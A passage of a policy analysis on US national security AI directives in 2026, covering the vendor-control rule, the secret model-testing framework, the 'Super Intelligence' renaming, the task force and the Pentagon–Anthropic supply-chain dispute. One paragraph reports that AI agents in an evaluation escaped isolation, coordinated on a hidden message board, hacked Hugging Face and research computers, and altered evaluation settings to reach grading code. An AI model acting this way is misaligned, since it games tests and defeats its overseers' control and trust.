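A new rule in the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its Claude models.

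Trump's rule restricts what a vendor is able to do, which is stricter than restricting what it promises to do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off. The surest way to comply is therefore to put a copy on government-controlled computers, but somebody then has to guard that copy too. The military would also have to correct or stop a malfunctioning system itself, since the people who understood it best could not intervene without permission. Trump did require systems to be "controllable", which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

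Trump gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days to draw up a roadmap for the computing needed to run models inside government, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI in national security work. He made this depend on Congress providing the money. The facilities seem intended for running very capable models, but he did not tell anyone to train a frontier model for the government.

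To protect models from theft, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government could share intelligence about threats, help to vet employees, attack the companies' systems in joint exercises to expose weak points, and improve the security of data centres. Trump singled out distillation as a danger. Someone can distil a model through the service that ordinary customers use, without breaking in as a thief would have to do to copy its weights. Securing data centres doesn't prevent this, so a company that sells access to its best model will always give away some of its advantage.

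The AI National Security Strategic Reserve was to be a pool of experts from outside government who could help agencies when needed. Officials had 120 days to begin setting it up. The reserve was needed because the government employs few people who understand frontier models, and the 2021 commission had recommended a civilian reserve of technologists for much the same reason.

### NSPM-11 beside NSM-25

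Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 in the new memorandum. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, said that Biden had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and let agencies become dependent on single vendors.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI | Forecast that AI may become more powerful and general-purpose | Prepares for "next-generation" systems without forecasting what they will do |
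| Frontier models | Defined by how close they are to the best performance | Mentioned but not defined |
| Adoption | Working group on purchasing; shared general-purpose systems | Faster purchasing from several vendors |
| Testing | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; NSA and Energy Department for classified ones | Common test methods from the NSA, Pentagon and intelligence agencies; a test range |
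| Limits on use | Companion framework that banned some uses and required extra care with others | A few bans in the text; a governance policy due within 90 days |
| Theft | Review of intelligence priorities; search for weak points in the supply chain | Partnerships with willing companies, including help with vetting and data centres |
| Vendors' power over military systems | No such rule | No vendor may be able to disable a system the military relies on |
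| Talent | Bring in skilled foreigners | Special pay, faster hiring and a reserve of outside experts |
| Advantage | Past technologies gave "a decisive edge" | Aims at "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" |

The two memorandums have a lot in common, and Trump kept more of Biden's policy than his staff admitted. In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen saw more continuity than change, rhetoric aside. Horowitz worked on new military technology in Biden's Pentagon, and Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

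Nguyen put more weight on the differences. He thought Biden had relied on a civilian body, while Trump was moving testing into the security agencies and making trust a condition of the contract. That is broadly right, but Biden had already assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA, and CAISI had signed up three more companies only a month before Trump's memorandum.

Trump did not mention AGI in NSPM-11 or the executive order. He took his definition of AI from the same broad statute as in January 2025. "Next-generation AI systems" might include AGI, but the phrase fits the following year's models just as well. NSM-25 had included a sentence about where the trend was heading, but Trump seemed more interested in what his agencies could obtain that summer.

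### How near this comes to a decisive asset

Both directives treat frontier models as a capability that exists now. They call for the government to use the models, keep others from stealing or disabling them, and prepare for when enemies have them too. Such a capability can, like radar, be very important without being decisive.

But cyber operations are a special case, because Mitre's example of a possible wonder weapon was a single disarming cyberattack. Mythos was well short of that but a step towards it, and for a short time an American company may have been the only one in the world with such a model. An official looking for a decisive asset might have asked how to use that time against China.

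In public, at least, officials used the head start to repair American software. Suppose a model finds 10,000 serious flaws in the programs that American banks and utilities run, and engineers can fix 1,000 a month. If China has a similar model six months later, 4,000 of the flaws will still be open. If engineers can fix 1,500 a month, 1,000 will be left. In this example, the value of the head start depends on what defenders fix before it runs out, so it makes sense for a clearinghouse to put the worst flaws first.

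The head start was probably short. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reported that experts soon realised other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or were close to having them. It quoted Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who thought China might be closer to its own Mythos than many in Washington hoped. A state that has repaired most of its flaws by the time its rivals catch up is unlikely to lose everything in one strike, which makes a decisive cyberattack harder for both sides.

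The public record may be misleading here. The cyber test, the threshold and NSPM-11's annex are classified, and the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. According to the White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 had called for using American capabilities in attack as well as defence. Officials could have had plans for Mythos that they would not describe in an executive order.

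Trump's promise of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" is harder to dismiss than Biden's phrase about a decisive edge, because it appears in a signed directive and an advantage that is both decisive and enduring is almost the definition of a decisive strategic asset. However, Trump expected to secure it "through these efforts", meaning quicker purchasing, secure supply chains, better training and closer work with companies. A rival could do all of these things too, and Trump gave no reason why China could not catch up. He also told agencies to review their policies every year to keep up with AI, so the advantage would apparently last only as long as they kept working at it.

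### A change of mind, or a change of models

Klare thought the administration had really changed its mind. In 2025 it had treated regulation as an obstacle in a race with China, but now it was taking a more "custodial" stance. He gave two causes. The first was that advanced models had begun to evade their developers' restrictions, and Mythos had shown how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. The second was that the quarrel with Anthropic had made officials unwilling to let companies decide how the armed forces could use AI.

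A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The administration had ended compulsory reporting within hours of taking office, and seventeen months later it was asking to see models before their release. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the June order but said Trump had discovered "belatedly" that he needed to redo something he had hastily dismantled. Horowitz's point about continuity also fits, because if Trump's policy in 2026 looked like Biden's in 2024, it had changed a great deal since January 2025.

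But Klare overstated how new some of it was. He presented the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance, although the July 2025 Action Plan had already called for tests of frontier models. The president also seems to have changed his position less than his staff did. He turned down the 90-day draft, and when he signed the shorter one, the White House announced that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying such overreach would harm free speech and innovation.

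The better explanation is probably that officials were responding to new capabilities they could see in the models. Bessent could worry about a model that could break into banks without having a view about AGI. This also explains why officials set up a test, a threshold and a clearinghouse specifically for cyber capabilities, but did nothing new about more general systems.

Other critics doubted that the safeguards in NSPM-11 would have much effect. Horowitz approved of the passages on accountability but wondered whether anyone would trust this White House to carry them out, since it had spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits. Nguyen thought the memorandum did not settle who decides what counts as lawful use of AI, and wanted Congress to do so in law.

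The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objected that Trump had scrapped Biden's list of prohibited and high-impact uses without replacing it, and that he promised to respect the civil liberties of American "citizens" when the Constitution also protects others who live in the country. The second objection is a fair reading of the text. The first is a little premature, because Trump had ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. But that order was a much weaker safeguard than Biden's list, and agencies were free to adopt models in the meantime.

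### What agencies had carried out

The clearinghouse made the most progress of the publicly known tasks. In July the White House (2026) announced it under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already collecting flaws from across industries and deciding which to deal with first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of bringing "a wartime footing" to the work. The White House gave no figures for flaws found or repaired.

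Officials also finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but they refused to publish it. Trump had ordered secrecy for the cyber test, but outsiders had expected to see the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House had no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it was not secret. On 4 August, the national cyber director's office went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered.

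Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to sources for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defined a covered model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and risks to national security. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or those risks. During the 30 days, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

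The limit on employees would slow a company's own use of its best model as well as its sales. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible. By then a company might have been using the model in its own research for months, and that period matters most to anyone who worries about AI that builds better AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein had suggested in May that the government survey developers every quarter about all their models, including those used only internally. It could have done this under the Defense Production Act, on which Biden had based his reporting rule.

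Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Once anyone can download a model, nobody can take it back, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exemption does fit the Action Plan, in which the White House said it wanted American open models to become the world's standard.

The secrecy brought a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in early September. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework. In October, Mingyan Liu wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public had no definition of a covered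 model and no criteria for trusted partners. She was also concerned that the NSA's director both set the standard and judged models by it, and she proposed that federally funded research centres check the tests. These centres already do secret work for the government and take no money from AI developers.

Progress on NSPM-11 is harder to track. Agencies had until 3 September to write its classified annex and the computing roadmap, and until 3 October to speed up purchasing, form partnerships with companies and start on the reserve of experts. Trump did not tell them to publish any of this, so outsiders would mostly have to infer progress from contracts, construction and budget requests.

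### The five tests

Neither directive mentions AGI or describes a system that matches people at most tasks. The House amendment of the same month does both, so the White House had such wording available.

The directives gave the government the ability to measure one important AI skill and instructed the intelligence agencies to prioritise foreign AI. Both would help officials notice a rival's progress. The directives didn't assign anyone to work out what AGI would do to the balance of power, although a different law required the Pentagon's steering committee to do so.

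The US government gave frontier models higher priority in June 2026 than at any earlier point in this history. The treasury secretary had called in the banks to discuss one of them, the director of the NSA would personally decide which were covered, and some deadlines were only 30 days. But the government was giving more priority to the security of computer networks and the military use of AI, not to AGI. Trump's phrase about a decisive and enduring advantage comes closer to passing the fourth test than anything Biden signed, but it fails because it comes with no explanation of why the advantage would endure.

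The government committed little new money. Both directives depend on whatever funds Congress provides, and the White House described GOLD EAGLE as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The budget director was to look for grant programmes with funds available. CISA, which had to protect civilian networks from the new models, had lost about a third of its staff, or roughly 1,000 people, and planned to hire a little over 300. Frazier and Rozenshtein put federal spending on non-defence AI research at about a tenth of the $32 billion that the 2021 commission had wanted by 2026. Trump also told officials to expand cyber hiring through the Tech Force, a recruitment programme that began in December 2025 and had brought in ten people by late May.

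## "Super intelligence" as an official name: the order, accord and task force of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the White House faced a broader alarm than the one over Mythos. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reported, as quoted in thezvi's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents also ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning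 that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to the risks.

The administration responded with a new name for the technology, an accord with the companies and a task force, all within a week. The name is the oddest of the three, because "superintelligence" already meant something close to AGI.

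### Executive Order 14434

Trump tried out the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super". The order cites no other consultation.

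He signed it on 29 September, a week after the speech, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order, number 14434, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. So does Executive Order 14409, the June order on covered frontier models, which the Federal Register printed with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

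The change began at once. Wiley found a notice on the website of NIST, the standards agency, saying that it was updating its communications to include the new term. The firm's main worry was that federal documents might gradually stop matching international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, which all refer to AI.

The order covers exactly the systems that the law already called AI, so even a program that recommends films now officially counts as super intelligence. Because the legal definition refers to "human-defined objectives", it might exclude a system that pursued its own goals, which is the kind of superintelligence people worry about most. Nobody wrote the definition with such systems in mind, but a government lawyer would probably argue that it covers them because people gave them their original task, as OpenAI did with its agents.

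Stanciuc reports that the White House, in its fact sheet, explained the change by saying that the old name implied the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used that name in a 1955 proposal for a summer research workshop. The White House may have a point, since a system that finds software flaws no person has noticed is doing more than copying. But its claim is about tools that people already use and doesn't forecast what later ones will do.

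### The definition due in November

Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact, and to consider whether it should replace the definition of AI in the statute. The 60 days ran out on 28 November. A week later, there was no public report that Kratsios had submitted the proposal or missed the deadline. He did not have to publish it, so he may have submitted it on time.

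Kratsios's proposal matters because it could give the term a capability threshold. If he defined SI as systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and Congress agreed, the government would have a legal category for something like AGI. But he has good reason to keep the definition broad if he wants one term to work in every statute. Wiley lists some of the laws that a new definition might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Those laws fund a lot of ordinary machine learning, and much of that research would lose its authorisation if Congress replaced "AI" in them with a category that only the most capable systems could meet.

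On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Kratsios described his general approach in a speech to the UN Security Council. According to Wiley's summary, he stressed growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and warned governments against new international structures that could hold back innovation. Kratsios also mentioned model testing, cyber defence and the prosecution of people who misuse AI. This is much the same programme as in the Action Plan and the June directives, under a new name.

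By then, other officials and legislators had set thresholds for similar terms, so readers of American policy documents now have to check which definition applies.

| Term | What a system must do to qualify | Covers a film recommender? | Covers an AGI that only matches people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as Bostrom uses it | Greatly exceed people in virtually every field | No | No |
| Super Intelligence, in the September order | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Yes |
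| Covered frontier model, in the June order | Reach a secret score in cyber operations | No | Almost certainly |
| Artificial superintelligence, in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | No | Yes |

The last row comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill that would punish anyone who built superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. When Senator Sanders was proposing this, the president was using almost the same word for software that the government had run for decades.

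### The accord with the companies

Trump signed the order after meeting technology executives at the White House, where they also signed an accord on super intelligence. The Fox Business report *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as a separate document from the order. Trump posted two pages online that ended with his signature and those of six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. These pages were presumably the accord, because an executive order needs only the president's signature, though Stanciuc took them for part of the order.

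The accord is voluntary. By Trump's account, it would in effect have the industry police itself (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A headline from the entertainment news site Deadline called it a "morally binding" pact (reproduced in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Vice President Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

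A company is most likely to honour a moral obligation when it would gain little by breaking it. Suppose five developers agree to be careful, and one of them could reach AGI six months early by cutting corners. If AGI is an ordinary product, that company would gain half a year of extra sales but lose some of its reputation, so it might well keep its word. But if the first company to have AGI gains a lead that the others can never close, its reputation among its former competitors hardly matters. An official who thought AGI would be decisive would therefore expect a voluntary pact to fail just when it was most needed.

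If the aim is to beat China, that official might still prefer the accord's promises to rules that would slow the companies down. A public pledge might also weaken the case for legislation. So an official could support the accord whether they thought AGI would decide the contest or had never thought about AGI.

The accord may also have more legal force than its description suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for more than twenty years it has used this power against firms that broke promises in their privacy policies. If an AI company broke a public promise it had made under the accord, the commission could try the same argument. The promise would have to matter to consumers and be specific enough to break. A pledge to act responsibly would probably be too vague.

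### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton was new to intelligence; his Senate confirmation hearing had been less than three months earlier. In Trump's first term he had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

The Associated Press named three of the other members, and Carter (2026) named two more, Vance and Bessent, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

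| Member | Post | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Oversees the agencies that watch foreign AI projects |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Has argued for cooperation with the companies over regulation |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Called in the heads of large banks over Mythos in April |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Enforces consumer protection law |
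| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Responsible for military research |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Oversees federal hiring |

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It resembles the temporary committee that SCSP proposed in January 2025, but SCSP wanted its committee to start crash programmes. Trump told the Force to coordinate federal efforts and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That list suits a government worried about public opinion better than an intelligence chief whose main concern was a race with China.

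Clayton said the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence", and that the interests of Americans came first. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) took the remark from a Wall Street Journal report, which also said that the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government was responsible for. After five years of commissions, orders and memorandums, the White House was still working out which parts of the problem it was responsible for.

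*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force first met on 15 October and adopted its charter. The next day, Clayton told CNBC that the members had agreed protocols, started a study of risks and set up committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). If the 120 days ran from the first meeting, the Force's report was due on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon's steering committee had to tell Congress what it had learned about AGI. Little of what the Force did after October had become public by early December.

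In its one firm demand, the Force told AI developers to report incidents in which their systems misbehaved and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton's background in securities law may explain this approach. American securities law relies heavily on disclosure, and a company can get into more trouble for hiding bad news from its investors than for the news itself.

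Incident reports would have told officials about the break-in at Hugging Face, but they are much less useful for spotting AGI, because under the Force's approach a company that built an AGI without an accident would have nothing to report. Under Biden's 2023 reporting rule, officials could have learned of a powerful model before it did anything.

Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that Clayton had received mostly positive marks in Washington, and that the Force was focusing on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. Current law can be forceful, as Anthropic found in June when the Commerce Department restricted its models. But laws about exports, fraud or unfair practices let officials respond to particular kinds of misconduct. They do not address who should own a system that can do most human work, or how to stop a rival from stealing it.

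### Talks with China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of that meeting differ.

Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports both versions. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned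 this agreement.

Bessent's version would go well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which covered one decision that leaders would rarely if ever make. Armed forces make thousands of other decisions, and "involved" can mean almost anything, including an officer approving a list of 500 targets in ten minutes. It is also unclear whether the rule would allow warships' guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles, as some can because a person would be too slow. Without a text, each country can decide for itself what it agreed to.

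The incident channel may prove the more useful result. After July, it was no longer far-fetched that a company's runaway agents could carry out a cyberattack. Officials could use the channel to explain that such an attack did not come from the government, which would slightly reduce the risk of a war by misjudgement.

The 2026 talks with China suggest, though they do not prove, that US officials expected China to have dangerous AI too, since there seems little point in agreeing guardrails with a country that is about to fall hopelessly behind. The talks are weaker evidence that officials thought AI unimportant. In 1946, when the United States alone had atomic bombs, it proposed at the United Nations to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority and eventually to give up its own weapons. Many of the officials behind that plan thought the bomb was the most important weapon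 ever made, and they also expected the US monopoly to end.

### Naming superintelligence without recognising it

Since 29 September 2026, every agency has had orders to write about super intelligence constantly. Read literally, the first test asks only whether the government names AGI, and it now does so several hundred times a day.

When Trump announced the Force, he promised to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "artificial intelligence" would not change what the sentence means, so it is not about superintelligence in the older sense. In section 1535 of the defence act, by contrast, Congress was writing about something that did not exist yet. It asked the Pentagon for a policy on systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, and the request would make no sense if "AGI" were replaced with "AI", because the Pentagon has had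 AI for decades.

The order also means that a memo's use of the term is no longer evidence that its writer takes superintelligence seriously. Suppose that before September half of the officials who took superintelligence seriously would have used the term in a memo on advanced AI, compared with one in fifty of those who did not. Finding the term would then have multiplied the odds that the writer took it seriously by 25. Now that both groups must use it, finding it does not change the odds. Analysts can also no longer use the word to warn that China may be two years from superintelligence, since by the official definition China has had it for many years. They can still use "AGI", which appears in the defence act and in the White House's science and technology strategy, and which now has a much clearer meaning than "superintelligence".

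However, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that Trump had adopted an existing technical term. At least some of his staff must have known what it meant, and four of the companies that signed the accord were openly trying to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The choice may have been a way of announcing that something very large had begun. Trump wrote that SI was something "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", which is a big claim even though he credited it to others. Words also influence what officials are willing to discuss. In 2025 a civil servant who raised superintelligence at a budget meeting risked sounding like a science fiction enthusiast. By the end of 2026 the word was in official use, which might make it easier to start discussing superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

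The name might equally make it harder to prepare for superintelligence. The order is called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which implies that the era has already begun, so officials may see no need to prepare for it. If they believe that superintelligence arrived in September 2026 and see that the country is much as it was, they may also conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, explains the order as Trump's attempt to rebrand the technology at a time when people were calling for limits on it.

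Trump has also called fears about AI a "hoax". This could be consistent with the new name, because a president who saw AGI purely as a prize might sincerely believe that the warnings about it were false. But the remark is hard to reconcile with a task force that was studying the risks and ordering companies to report accidents. On hazards, at least, his staff seem to have taken the events of the summer more seriously than he did in public.

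So the renaming does not pass the first test, which depends on what officials describe rather than the word they use. Conversely, British officials gave their wartime atomic bomb project the meaningless name "Tube Alloys" but understood perfectly well what they were building. The plainest statement about AGI from Trump's White House remains the single line in the strategy of August 2026, written in the old vocabulary a month before the new name.

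### What the autumn measures add on the other tests

The Force was a real advance in how the government studied AI. Biden's directives and the June orders had given agencies parts of the problem, such as cyber tests or theft, while the Force had to report on the risks and opportunities of AI as a whole and on the government's role in it. Its members were senior enough to act on its findings. The broad remit was also a weakness, because a report on all of AI could cover fraud, jobs, children's use of chatbots and power prices, and mention AGI only in an annex or not at all. The Pentagon's committee had a narrower and more relevant question, but there was less sign that anyone was working on it.

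AI was a higher priority for the government in the autumn of 2026 than in any earlier period covered here. The president had spoken about it at the United Nations, met the heads of the main companies, discussed it with Xi and created a body that reported to him and included the vice president. Roosevelt spent less time on the atomic bomb in 1940. But much of this attention followed a public scare, and presidents often set up task forces when voters are worried. Whether AI remains a priority after news coverage fades will be better evidence of how much it matters to officials.

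Nothing in the order's reported terms or in the announcements describes the technology as decisive. Clayton spoke of staying the leaders and Trump of continuing to lead, and a country can lose a lead. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also weak evidence that they saw AI as decisive, because Britain industrialised first and the United States had overtaken it in manufacturing by the end of the nineteenth century. Britain's head start was still decisive for many of the peoples it conquered in the meantime, so a temporary lead can have permanent effects if it lasts long enough. Neither Clayton nor Trump made this argument, though it would have been a serious reason to treat AI as a decisive asset.

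The measures also created few obligations. The order changed terminology, the accord depended on the signers' good faith, and the task force worked with existing laws. The demand for incident reports was the only new burden on the companies, and it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

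## Whether officials acted as if AGI were decisive

Up to December 2026, no public official document explained why the first country to have AGI would gain a lead its rivals could never close. But officials can act on a belief they leave out of public documents, to keep it secret or avoid an argument, so their conduct is separate evidence of what they believed.

### The argument from conduct

The argument has three steps:

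1. Officials who thought AGI decisive would pay for it, seek control of it, guard it from theft and deny rivals the means to build it.
2. By December 2026, US officials had done each of these things only in part.
3. So they probably did not yet think AGI decisive.

The conclusion is only probable, because people do not always act on their beliefs. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 20% chance that the officials who matter think AGI decisive, and expects officials who think so to act this half-heartedly one time in ten and other officials to do so seven times in ten. After seeing how officials acted, the outsider should lower the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.56), or about 3%. But if officials who thought AGI decisive had good reasons to hold back and would act this way half the time, the chance would be about 15%. The argument therefore depends largely on how many good reasons there are for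 holding back, and on which parts of the record they can explain.

### Money

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion between them that year on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres for AI. That is about 2% of US GDP, or five times the share that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year.

Federal spending was tiny in comparison. Frazier and Rozenshtein put non-defence AI research at about $3 billion a year. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in fiscal 2026, much of it for drones that have little to do with AGI. Even if both sums are counted in full, four companies planned to spend nearly forty times as much as the government.

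The tax system also provides some hidden support. Under the tax law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it buys it, instead of over about six tax years. On $100 billion of servers, this cuts the first year's tax bill by up to $21 billion, but the company pays more tax later, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. At 5% interest, the benefit is worth about $1.7 billion. If $400 billion of the four companies' spending qualified, they would gain about $7 billion, roughly twice what the government spends on non-defence AI research. However, Congress gave the same deduction to every industry, so it isn't evidence of how officials viewed AGI.

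The gap between public and private spending is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1942 nobody but the government would pay for an atomic bomb, but an official in 2026 could think AGI decisive and still see no reason to add $50 billion to the companies' $650 billion. Government spending on work that the companies had less reason to fund, such as independent testing and protection from foreign spies, is better evidence. The AI Safety Institute received about $10 million from Congress in 2024, and the directives of June 2026 brought little new money for either purpose. Officials who thought AGI decisive would probably have funded this work first, because it cost little and the companies could not be relied on to pay for it.

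### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's most forceful attempt to control a frontier developer began as a disagreement over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI made possible.

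Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case more calmly, arguing that commanders can't be sure what a system they rely on will do when they need it if the vendor reserves control over its lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

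Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally applied the label under two separate laws. The courts have so far disagreed about the label.

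| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
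| Main reason | Officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them | The company's motives don't matter if it can change how Claude behaves |

Lin found that the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. The company had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". In her view, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not use a national security label to punish a critic.

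The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed military needs during an active conflict against what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September its majority reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic's replacement would also have to obey the secretary or be named a threat.

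The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as MeriTalk explained after the first rulings in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the full court to grant it because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

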